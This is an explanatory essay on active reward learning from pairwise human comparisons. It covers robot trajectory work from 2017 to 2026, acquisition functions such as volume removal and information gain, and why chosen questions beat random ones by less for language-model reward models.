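# Why active reward learning gains in low-dimensional robotics shrink for language-model reward models

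## Learning a reward from comparisons, and choosing which comparisons to ask

Reward learning is machine learning for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Most people can tell a good summary from a bad one, or a clean backflip from a clumsy one, without being able to state the rule. So researchers collect human judgements and fit a function, called a reward model, to them. The reward model gives a score to each output, such as a text or a robot's trajectory (the sequence of states and movements it goes through). Engineers then make the machine produce outputs that score high.

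The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a typical answer took three to five seconds. Text takes longer to compare: Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, allow five minutes for a pair of summaries, so 100,000 comparisons would keep one person busy full-time for over four years. Active reward learning tries to reduce this time by letting the learning program choose which comparisons to put to people. In robotics, where the reward may consist of a handful of weights, this can save a lot of time. With language models, the advantage over randomly drawn comparisons is often small or absent, although some recent work reports large gains.

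### Why people compare instead of scoring

People can compare two options without a shared scale, but scoring them requires one. One person may give a seven out of ten to something another would give a five, and the same person's scores may drift over an afternoon. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image project in which researchers ran eight extra experiments to bring the scores from seven sessions onto one scale. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

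*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) both point out that the argument that scores contain everything comparisons do, and more, assumes people make the same errors in both tasks. The argument is that a score from 0 to 100 distinguishes about a hundred levels, while a choice between two options yields at most one bit, and that anyone who has the scores can sort them to recover the comparisons. In the 2014 paper's experiments, which covered a variety of tasks, single scores were often much noisier than single comparisons, and comparisons gave better estimates once their noise was low enough.

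Whether ratings or comparisons work better therefore has to be tested for each task. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, but finds that the strength of comparisons lies in ordering close contenders. That case is probably more relevant to language models, whose answers to a prompt are often all passable. Common practice has settled on relative judgements anyway, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some projects let people mark how strongly they prefer A to B on a five- or eight-step scale, but then often discard the strength and train only on the choice.

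### The logistic choice model

To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how a person with a given reward in mind answers. Nearly everyone in this field uses the logistic model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that the person picks A about 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 95% when r(A) is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

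Predictions depend only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes none of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a consequence for language models as a proposition. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, even a different amount for each prompt, leaves every predicted choice between two answers to the same prompt unchanged. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot reveal whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. Doubling every reward does change the predictions, because a wider spread of rewards represents more consistent choices.

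The model is an approximation, and people deviate from it in known ways. One is that they sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, whereas the formula's error rate falls towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 95% above to about 91%.

### Fitting the reward model and using it

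Fitting means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P(the option the person chose). The penalty is 0.31 if the current reward model scores the chosen option 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the total penalty, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

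A robot's reward function can be very simple. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes each trajectory by a few fixed features and assumes a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of those features. Only the weights are unknown, and they differ between users. In the paper's running example, a household robot clears plates from a table, and users differ on how fast it should move and how far it should stay from obstacles.

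With so few unknowns, one can keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best guess. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each weighting by the probability of that answer under that weighting, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are only two weightings, equally likely at first, and the person picks trajectory A, which had a 90% chance of being picked under the first weighting and 20% under the second. The first weighting now has probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. The distribution after all answers so far is called the posterior, and a planning program can search for the trajectory that scores best under it.

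A language reward model starts from a network that already predicts text. Engineers add a small linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number, then train the combined model on human choices. According to Lambert, they usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. The finished model has two main uses. It can rank several answers so that the user gets only the best one (best-of-N sampling), or it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write higher-scoring answers.

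### Active selection and the random baseline

By default, the pairs that people compare are drawn at random. Under active selection, the learner picks pairs based on what it has already learned, trains on the answers, and picks again. The hope behind active learning is that a learner that can choose its data will reach greater accuracy with fewer labels (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*).

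Testing whether active selection helps requires a random baseline, in which the same learner is trained on the same number of comparisons, drawn at random from the same source. Matching the source is easy to get wrong. If the active learner chooses among newly generated pairs while the baseline draws from an old dataset, the experiment measures the combined effect of the source and the selection method.

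One can read the result in two directions. Settles has a toy problem with two clouds of points, where a classifier trained on 30 random labels gets 70% right and one trained on 30 chosen labels gets 90%. That is the gain in accuracy for a fixed number of labels. The other reading fixes the accuracy and counts labels:

label ratio = labels the random baseline needs / labels active selection needs.

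Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, formally define this quantity as "data efficiency". In one artificial example, random sampling needs about 1,000 labels to reach 16% error and active selection needs about 200, so the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 means active selection gave no gain, and a ratio below 1 means it did worse than random sampling. The ratio is specific to a target error and can differ greatly from the gain in accuracy. Where both learning curves have nearly flattened, improving accuracy by half a percentage point may take thousands more labels.

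### Two kinds of uncertainty

The natural strategy of asking about whatever the learner is unsure of goes wrong if it does not separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and would shrink with more labels, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the answers and would not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give fifty-fifty odds in both cases, but only the question about the word can be settled by looking up the answer.

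Bıyık and colleagues describe a plate-clearing robot that can move at anything from 0 to 10 metres per second and doesn't know which speed the user prefers. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but the user cannot tell those speeds apart and answers almost at random, so the uncertainty about the answer is almost purely aleatoric. If the robot asks about 2 and 8 instead, the learner is just as unable to predict the answer, but the uncertainty is epistemic because the user knows the answer at once.

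Suppose someone asks a language model for a poem about the sea without specifying a length, and half the raters prefer a four-line version while half prefer a long one. A thousand more labels on that pair would confirm the even split but would not help predict the next rater's choice. By contrast, a reward model trained without any medical questions has no basis for predicting whether raters want a warning to see a doctor, and a few dozen comparisons might well settle that. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced most disagreements between annotators to causes such as response style and underspecified tasks, like the poem request.

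The poem example also shows that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can move. If the learner knew which rater was answering, it could predict much of the disagreement, which counts as noise only for a model with one reward for everybody. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point that an extra feature in the data can resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that the two kinds cannot be split exactly, and cites experiments in which estimators built for one kind predicted the other about as well. The distinction is still useful for defining a good question, even if neither part can be measured cleanly.

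### From uncertainty to a choice

An acquisition function is the rule that turns the learner's uncertainty into a score for each possible comparison. The learner asks whichever comparison scores highest. The version that follows most directly from the distinction above comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*:

score = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known).

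Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer and the second is the aleatoric part, so subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic part. This difference equals the amount by which the answer should, on average, reduce the uncertainty about the reward parameters. It is much easier to compute in this form because there are only two possible answers, while there may be very many parameters.

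Made-up probabilities for the robot show the size of the effect. Suppose half the posterior favours slow movement and half favours fast. On 2 against 8, each half predicts its own answer with 95% confidence. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.29 would remain if the reward were known, so the score is 0.71. On 4.9 against 5.1, each half predicts its own answer with only 52% confidence. The total is still 1 bit, but nearly all of it would remain if the reward were known, so the score is about 0.001. Ranking by total uncertainty alone would rate the two questions equal, although the first is about 600 times as informative. Houlsby and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations that, in classification, such a rule repeatedly selects questions from the noisiest regions.

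Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a large neural network's hundreds of millions of parameters, so the usual substitute is an ensemble of several models trained on the same task. When the models' predictions for a comparison differ, the learner takes epistemic uncertainty to be high. How closely the ensemble approximates the posterior matters a lot for language models.

### Questions made to order and questions from a pool

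An acquisition function can only rank the candidate questions it is given. Settles distinguishes learners that synthesize their questions from learners that select them from a pool. In the robot work of Bıyık and colleagues, an optimizer searches the robot's possible movements for the set of trajectories that makes the most informative question. If the learner needs two trajectories that differ almost only in speed, it can often get them.

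But human labellers may be unable to interpret synthesised queries. Settles recounts that when Baum and Lang tried synthesis on handwritten characters in 1992, the learner produced hybrid shapes that no one could recognise. Settles warned that synthesised text might likewise be gibberish. Work on language models therefore mostly uses a candidate pool of texts that some model has already written. Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from a dataset of summaries and kept the one from each draw that looked most informative. They noted that pairs of summaries written for the purpose might be more informative than any in the dataset.

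The number of candidates drawn for each query also limits how much active selection can help. Picking one comparison out of 16 can raise the share of any type at most sixteenfold. If highly instructive comparisons make up one in a thousand of the pool, they will be at most 1.6% of what people label, even with a perfect acquisition function.

### Three conditions for a gain

Even a perfect method of active selection can beat the random baseline only if some comparisons would improve the reward model noticeably more than others.

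The learner must also predict which pairs will be more informative before anyone labels them. Disagreement within an ensemble can't identify pairs on which all the members make the same mistake, even though labels for those pairs would help.

The pool of candidate comparisons must also contain the valuable ones. If none of the candidate answers admits to being unsure, comparing them can't show whether people like such admissions. In a formal version of this point, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty remains no matter how much data is collected from the usual source, but disappears after a single observation obtained in a different way.

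Gleave and Irving considered much the same explanations for why actively chosen comparisons of summaries had not outperformed random ones: poor uncertainty estimates, a poor acquisition function, and data points that are all about equally informative.

The robot setting tends to meet all three conditions. With only a few weights, a question about a poorly known weight gives far more information than one about a weight the learner already knows well. A computer can approximate the posterior by sampling, and the optimizer can construct informative questions. With language models, each condition is in doubt. Pretraining may leave so little to learn that almost any set of comparisons is enough. The available estimates of uncertainty may be wrong. The candidates often come from a single model answering a single prompt, so they may be too similar for it to matter which ones are compared.

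## Robot trajectories and linear rewards, 2017 to 2019

Active reward learning with a linear reward took its usual form in 2017, in experiments with a simulated car. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that designs pairs of driving manoeuvres for a person to compare, then uses the answers to estimate how much weight to give lane-keeping, speed and a few other features. Studies in 2018 and 2019 made the questions faster to compute and easier for people to answer.

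The usual alternative was to learn from demonstrations. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the doctoral thesis that sets out the method in full, gives two reasons for avoiding them. People struggle to coordinate the seven joints of a robot arm, and drivers can only show a car how they drive, which may not be how they want the car to drive.

### From trajectories to weights

In symbols, the linear reward of a trajectory ξ is

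R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ).

The researchers design the features φ by hand, and the program learns the weights w. The 2017 car has five features, which measure how well it keeps away from the edges of the road, stays in its lane, keeps its speed near the limit, points along the road and avoids the other car. Later versions use four features, which measure distance to the nearest lane, speed, heading and distance to other cars. In the 2019 version, the lane feature is the average of exp(−30d²) over the trajectory, where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre. It equals 1 for a car that stays at the centre of a lane and about 0.3 for one that stays 0.2 units away.

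Each question consists of two trajectories, A and B, with the same starting position and the same behaviour by the other car. Under the logistic choice model, the answer depends only on the difference in their features, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ)).

Suppose a question compares trajectories A and B on two features, lane-keeping and speed, with ψ = (1, −1), so A keeps its lane better and B is faster. The model predicts that a user with weights (0.8, 0.6), who likes both features, picks A 55% of the time, and that a user with weights (0.9, −0.3), who dislikes speed, picks A 77% of the time. If the person picks A, the second weighting becomes more probable relative to the first.

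Before the person answers any questions, every weighting inside a ball of radius 1 is equally likely. Sadigh limits the weights to this ball because multiplying them all by the same positive number never changes which trajectory has the higher reward. Larger weights predict more consistent choices, so the ball also limits how consistent the predicted choices can be. In the example above, no weighting inside the ball gives A more than about an 80% chance of being chosen.

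The weightings that rate A and B equally form a flat surface through the centre of the ball, which separates the weightings that favour A from those that favour B. When the person picks A, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the weightings on B's side, most of all for those far from the surface. After several questions, most of the probability lies in a small region.

### Sampling the posterior

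The product of all these updates gives the relative probability of any two weightings, but turning it into actual probabilities would require an integral over the whole ball. The program avoids the integral by using a Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the ball. At each point it proposes a small step, which it always takes if the new weighting is more probable. Otherwise, it takes the step with a probability equal to the new weighting's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the weightings it visits can be used as samples to approximate the posterior. The 2018 experiments used 1,000 samples.

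Random-walk sampling works well here because the posterior is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm has no dips between high points. The walk therefore cannot get stuck on one peak and miss another. The logistic formula is log-concave in w when the reward is linear in w, and so is any product of such formulas, so the posterior stays log-concave after any number of answers. Sadigh also replaces the logistic formula with a simpler curve, min(1, exp(w · ψ)) for the answer A, which equals 1 for weightings that favour A and falls exponentially for those that favour B. The centre of the ball then always has maximum probability, so the walk can start there without a separate search.

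### Volume removal

To choose a question, Sadigh and colleagues maximize the "volume" that the answer will remove, where volume means the total probability before rescaling. It starts at 1. If the person picks A, each weighting keeps a share of its probability equal to its prediction for A, so what remains is the average prediction for A across the posterior. If that average is 0.7, the answer A removes 0.3 of the volume and the answer B removes 0.7. The program considers the worse case and looks for the question that maximizes

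min(average P(A preferred), average P(B preferred)).

The largest possible value is 0.5, so volume removal in effect picks the question whose two possible answers are closest to equally likely under the learner's model.

The program constructs that question from scratch. In the driving task, a trajectory consists of five steering and five acceleration commands, so a pair has twenty numbers to adjust, as well as the starting state and the other car's movements. Because the program averages over a fixed list of sampled weightings, it can calculate how the objective changes with each number, and a standard optimizer adjusts them all to increase the objective. The resulting trajectories always obey the car's dynamics, but the optimizer may stop at a local maximum, where small changes no longer help even though a very different question would be better.

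Choosing one question at a time is greedy, since a question that looks second best now might lead to better ones later. Sadigh proves that the greedy program still removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy removes, provided it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Removing 95% as much volume as the best strategy takes three times as many questions. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question removes no more volume on average when asked later than when asked earlier. It does not account for errors from sampling or local maxima, and Sadigh warns that even a perfect search could make little progress if the available trajectories are uninformative.

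### The 2017 driving experiment

To measure success, the researchers picked a hidden set of true weights, simulated a user who answered according to them, and tracked the alignment between the learned and true weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, averaged over the posterior. It is 0 at the start, when the posterior is spread evenly over all directions, and 1 when every sampled weight vector points in the same direction as the true one. An alignment of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees.

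Sadigh compared the method with two baselines. The "non-synthesis" baseline searched a fixed sample of questions instead of constructing new ones. The "non-active" baseline drew a random scenario and two random weightings from the current posterior, then showed the user the best trajectory under each. Its questions depend on earlier answers, so it is not a random baseline in the sense of the previous section. Sadigh chose it because completely random trajectories would have been too weak a baseline.

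The full method beat both the non-active baseline (t = 122.4) and the non-synthesis one (t = 35.4) in paired t-tests, each over 2,000 pairs of measurements. The average lead was therefore about 2.7 standard deviations of the paired differences in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The lead was very regular, but these numbers cannot be converted into a label ratio. The simulation ran for 200 questions, so many of the pairs are probably successive points on the same learning curves, which would inflate the t-values.

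In a variant of the experiment, Sadigh let the program pick any feature difference, without having to find real trajectories that produce it. Active selection still helped, but constructing questions no longer had any advantage over searching a fixed sample. The space of feature differences has only five dimensions, so a sample covers it well, and searching the sample avoids getting stuck at local maxima.

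Real people also tested the system. Each answered ten questions, and the program started from a reference distribution instead of a blank one. They preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights. But most ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limited features and simulator, so the study did not show that the system could adapt to individual tastes. The study was also not meant to compare active questions with other kinds.

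### Batches of ten, and the 2018 exceptions

Constructing each question took so long that the method was awkward to use with a person waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, gave up some of the optimization for speed. They sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance, scored them against the current posterior, and asked ten questions before updating it.

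The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical, so Bıyık and Sadigh tried several ways of picking ten varied questions from the 200 with the highest scores. Successive elimination performed best on average. It repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the one with the lower score, until ten are left. Taking the top ten directly performed worst of the batch methods. Batching also makes the theoretical guarantee ten times weaker, because only one question per batch counts as useful in the proof.

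They tested the methods on five simulated tasks, each with between three and six features, and on an abstract linear system in which the program controls the features directly. The savings in computing time were large:

| Task | Features | Seconds per question, one at a time | Seconds per question, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver (a car in traffic) | 4 | 79.2 | 5.3–5.7 |
| Lunar Lander (a landing spacecraft) | 6 | 177.4 | 4.1–4.2 |
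| Mountain Car (a car climbing a hill) | 3 | 96.4 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Swimmer (a swimming robot) | 3 | 188.9 | 3.8–4.1 |
| Tosser (a robot throwing an object at baskets) | 4 | 149.3 | 3.8–4.3 |

At these speeds, computing 70 driving questions would take about an hour and a half one at a time, and six or seven minutes in batches. The batch figure is a little low because it leaves out the time Bıyık and Sadigh spent sampling the 500,000 pairs beforehand. They argue that batches would still be faster with that time included, since the one-at-a-time method has to resample the posterior after every answer.

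This study did include a true random baseline. In the linear system, one-at-a-time selection learned fastest per question, followed by the batch methods and then random questions. The label ratio was therefore above 1, but Bıyık and Sadigh present the gain as learning curves and a ranking, without stating how many questions active selection saved. They attribute the slower learning with random questions to redundancy, because many of those questions cover what earlier answers have already settled.

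One-at-a-time selection did poorly on Lunar Lander and Tosser, even though using every answer immediately should have given it an advantage. Bıyık and Sadigh suspected that the optimizer was getting stuck. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, ran an extended version of the study with 100 random sets of true weights per task and found the same two failures. They attributed the failures to the step that constructs trajectories, which does not work in these two environments. Batch selection avoids this problem by searching a list. They write that one-at-a-time selection from the same list would do even better, but scoring 500,000 pairs after every answer would be too slow.

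The failures are therefore weak evidence against choosing questions, but they show that an optimizer free to construct any question can do worse than a search through a large random sample. The 2024 study also compares chosen and random questions more cleanly, because its new batch method and the random baseline drew from the same 500,000 pairs. Over the first four minutes of learning, including computing time, the batch method was clearly ahead of both random questions and one-at-a-time selection.

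The simulated user is a more serious limitation. In the 2018 study, only the linear system had noisy answers. In the five robot tasks, the simulated user knew the true weights and never made a mistake, and the 2024 study used error-free users throughout. An error-free user can distinguish two trajectories whose rewards differ by a millionth, so it can answer even a near-tie correctly, and that answer can split the remaining weightings in half. A real person would have to guess. Volume removal, which Bıyık and Sadigh used in 2018, seeks out questions whose answers are hard to predict, whatever the reason, so error-free simulations hide its main weakness, which is that it can choose questions people can only guess at.

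Ten people also took part, each answering 150 questions in Driver and 150 in Tosser, all chosen by successive elimination. In Driver, about 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving when the researchers fixed the speed and let the program optimize the steering. Tosser needed about 100. These figures roughly indicate how many answers people must give to learn four weights, but they do not measure how many answers the selection saved, because nobody answered random questions.

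The study found differences between people, which the 2017 study had not. In Tosser, some participants aimed for the far basket and three preferred the near one. In Driver, one participant would rather hit the other car than leave the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. The posterior was noticeably wider for those two drivers.

### Identical trajectories and information gain

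Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that the volume removal objective has a flaw. Suppose the program shows the user the same trajectory twice. Every weighting then predicts a 50% chance of each answer, so the average is also 50% and the question gets the maximum score of 0.5. Whatever the user answers, Bayes' rule halves the probability of every weighting. This removes half the volume, but rescaling restores the original posterior.

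The 2017 guarantee does not rule this out, because it covers only how much volume is removed, not how much the program learns. A program that always showed identical pairs would remove volume at the best possible rate and learn nothing. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice because its optimizer fails to find the global maximum and stops at other questions, which are often more useful.

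With real users, the more common problem is that the two trajectories are nearly identical. Volume removal would select the plate-clearing robot's question comparing speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which the user can't reliably answer.

The repair is to score questions by information gain, the acquisition function from Houlsby and colleagues that subtracts the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. With sampled weightings the calculation is short. For each sample, compute the probability that the person picks A, then take the entropy of the average probability and subtract the average of the separate entropies. The table does this for three questions with made-up predictions from four samples:

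| Question | P(A preferred) under each sample | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The samples disagree | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mostly settled already | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Volume removal does not distinguish the useless question in the first row from the useful one in the second. Information gain gives identical trajectories a score of 0, the lowest possible. It takes about as much computation as volume removal and also has diminishing returns, so greedy selection has a similar guarantee, stated in terms of information. Information gain does not ensure that the options look sensible. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), a paper on learning the features themselves, shows an informative driving question in which neither trajectory is realistic.

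Bıyık and colleagues also tried letting people answer "about equal". In their model, a person tends to give this answer when the difference in reward is small compared with a threshold. At the threshold they used, someone shown two identical trajectories would say "about equal" 46% of the time. With this option, identical trajectories no longer maximize volume removal, which allows a fairer test of whether information gain has any further advantage.

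### The 2019 simulations and user studies

The simulations covered a linear system, Driver, Tosser and a reaching task for Fetch, a robot with a mobile base and an arm. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random sets of true weights and used both acquisition functions to choose from 500,000 pairs of random trajectories. The simulated users made mistakes this time. Information gain learned significantly faster than volume removal in all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" option. It also did better when the program constructed its own trajectories. The researchers left Fetch out of that test because the search would have taken too long.

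The users' mistakes help explain the result. They gave far more wrong answers to volume-removal questions than to information-gain questions, and the difference was largest early on, when a wrong answer most misleads later choices. Uniformly random questions produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did. A random pair usually differs in some visible way, so a badly designed active learner can draw more wrong answers than random questions do, even when its questions would be more informative if answered correctly.

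The researchers then recruited 15 people for Driver and Tosser and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier. Volume removal produced several questions whose options they could not tell apart, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant in Driver and Tosser. After those two tasks, participants compared trajectories optimized for the weights learned with each method, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain.

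This is good evidence for information gain over volume removal, and unlike the earlier results it includes real people's judgements of the final behaviour. It does not measure the gain over random selection, because both methods chose their questions actively. Choosing questions well helped in the 2017, 2018 and 2019 experiments, but no label ratio was reported for any of them.

The 2019 paper also gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The program assigns each question a penalty, for the user's time for example, in the same units as information. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the program should stop exactly when the penalty for even the best remaining question exceeds the information it would provide. Because of diminishing returns, no later series of questions can make up for the loss. In simulations the rule stopped close to the best point, although the researchers had first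 used 100 simulated users to set the penalty.

### The linear method in 2026

Some later work, such as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), replaces the weighted sum with more flexible functions, but the linear version is still in use. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps the weighted sum, the unit ball, Metropolis sampling and the information-gain formula from 2019, but changes the learner's prior before the first question.

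In the setting Merker and colleagues study, a person has given the robot some demonstrations but neglected some features. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from the laptop but ignore how close it passes to people. A posterior based on those demonstrations can be confidently wrong about the neglected feature, and the first few questions are then needed to correct the mistake. Their method keeps the estimates for well-taught features and erases those for neglected ones. It also uses a language model to identify irrelevant objects and pushes their weights towards zero. Information gain then directs the questions to the neglected features by itself.

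They tested this on two simulated tasks with a robot arm, each with four relevant features and four distractors. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the corrected starting point beat ordinary active learning by 13.0% in reward after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and so did telling people which feature to focus on.

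Both sides of that comparison chose their questions by information gain, so the improvement comes from better prior beliefs. The size of this benefit varied in a demonstration with a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the earlier teaching had neglected the distance to a cat (represented by a box) or to the stove, ordinary active learning still brought the knife too close after ten questions, and Merker and colleagues report that random questions led to the same failure. When the teaching had neglected only the direction of the blade, active learning and random questions both did about as well as the corrected method. Blade direction varied widely across the set of trajectories, so even random pairs were likely to differ in it. Trajectories that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove were less common, so fewer comparisons could teach the robot to balance the two.

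## When chosen questions beat random ones

A learner that chooses its questions can beat random selection in two ways. It can skip questions whose answers it can already predict, and it can ask more about features that seldom differ in random pairs, such as the distances to the cat and the stove. The robot learners could gain from both. A few calculations with made-up numbers illustrate how large each gain can be. Noisy answers shrink the gain from skipping predictable questions, and there is no gain from asking more about seldom-differing features when the features are evenly spread.

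### One threshold and error-free answers

Suppose a user wants a robot to go around a rug unless the detour is too long. Detours range from 0 to 1 in length, and t is the longest one the user accepts. Each question offers the direct route and a detour of length x, and the user picks the direct route exactly when x is greater than t.

A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range halves it with every answer, so seven answers leave 1/128 of the range and locate t to within 1%. If the learner instead asks about n random detours, the nearest one on each side of t is on average about 1/(n + 1) away, which leaves a range of about 2/(n + 1). Shrinking that range to 1% takes about 200 questions, nearly 30 times as many.

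Reaching 0.1% precision takes 10 chosen questions or about 2,000 random ones, a ratio of 200. The ratio grows with precision because the learner can already predict the answer to any question outside the remaining range. Once that range is down to 1% of its original size, 99 out of 100 random questions fall outside it.

### The same threshold with noisy answers

Now let the user answer according to the logistic model, with t = 0.5:

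p = P(direct route preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − t))).

The number k sets how reliably the user distinguishes acceptable detours from ones that are too long. If a detour is 0.1 too long, the user rejects it 98% of the time at k = 40 but only 60% of the time at k = 4.

Statisticians measure how much an answer reveals about t by its Fisher information, which here equals k²p(1 − p). Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The most informative question is at x = t, where p = 0.5 and the information is k²/4. For x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average information is k·tanh(k/4).

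| | k = 40 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the best question | 400 | 4 |
| Average information from a random question | 40 | 3.05 |
| Best questions needed for a standard error of 0.01 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Random questions needed for the same | 250 | about 3,300 |
| Label ratio | 10 | 1.3 |

The added noise at k = 4 makes the best question 100 times less informative than at k = 40, but the average random question only 13 times less. At k = 40, the probability of a given answer is between 10% and 90% over only 11% of the range, so most random questions have predictable answers and teach the learner little. At k = 4, even the most extreme detour gets the less likely answer 12% of the time, so few questions are predictable and skipping them saves little. The ratios also slightly overstate the advantage of active selection, because the learner would have to know t already to ask exactly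 at t.

A hard choice can still be informative. With a linear reward, the information in an answer depends on both p(1 − p) and the square of the feature difference ψ. The choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second was useless because ψ is close to zero for those speeds. The detour question is also hard, but its two routes are very different and their advantages happen to cancel, so a small shift in the weights would change the answer.

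### Features that rarely vary

An answer gives information about a feature's weight only if the two options differ in that feature. If 5% of random pairs differ in it, then about five of 100 random questions give information about its weight. A learner that chooses such pairs for half of its 100 questions gets 50, and so ten times the information about that weight. Noise does not reduce this ratio as long as the answers to chosen and random questions are equally noisy.

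The benefit of choosing questions depends on how the reward model will be used. On randomly drawn test pairs, the rare feature matters in only 5% of cases, so learning it perfectly improves accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points over guessing. Learning it can matter more for a robot that plans for the highest reward, because the robot may drive straight at whatever the reward model failed to penalize.

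Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can fail for language models. In their extreme example, all prompts but one give the learner information about the same combination of two reward weights, while the exception depends on a different combination. With T labels from N random prompts, the chance that the learner never sees the exception and then chooses the wrong answer to it is at least 1 − 2T/N, or 98% for 100 labels and 10,000 prompts. Their algorithm chooses both the prompts and the answers, and the upper bound on its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

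The theorem is weaker evidence for everyday use than it may sound. Das and colleagues score a learner by its worst prompt, so a mistake on one prompt in 10,000 counts as much as the same mistake on every prompt. They also set the rewards so far apart that annotators pick the worse answer only once in N comparisons.

Rarity does matter in real text data, though. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) studies text-pair classification where, for instance, 99.99% of pairs have the same label. A random sample of a thousand pairs would probably contain none with the other label. Labeling pairs the model was unsure of gave significant gains over picking training pairs by fixed rules. Preference data has no such rare label, because swapping the two options swaps the answer, so any rarity has to be in the features.

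### Evenly spread features and optimal design

Long before active learning, statisticians studied how to spread questions over several features, which they called optimal experimental design. They use a matrix M, the average of ψψᵀ over the questions asked. Its diagonal entries measure how much each feature varies, and its other entries show which features vary together. If all answers are equally noisy and depend linearly on the weights, the uncertainty about the weights after N answers is proportional to M⁻¹/N.

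A D-optimal design spreads the questions to maximize the determinant of M, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights. Another aim is to minimize the largest prediction variance, where the variance for a comparison is proportional to ψᵀM⁻¹ψ. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that the same designs achieve both aims, and that under these designs the largest value of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ equals d, the number of weights.

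The number d appears because ψᵀM⁻¹ψ always averages d over the questions asked, however the budget is divided among them. The largest value cannot be below the average, so a design is optimal when no available question has a value above d. Any question with a higher value should get more of the budget.

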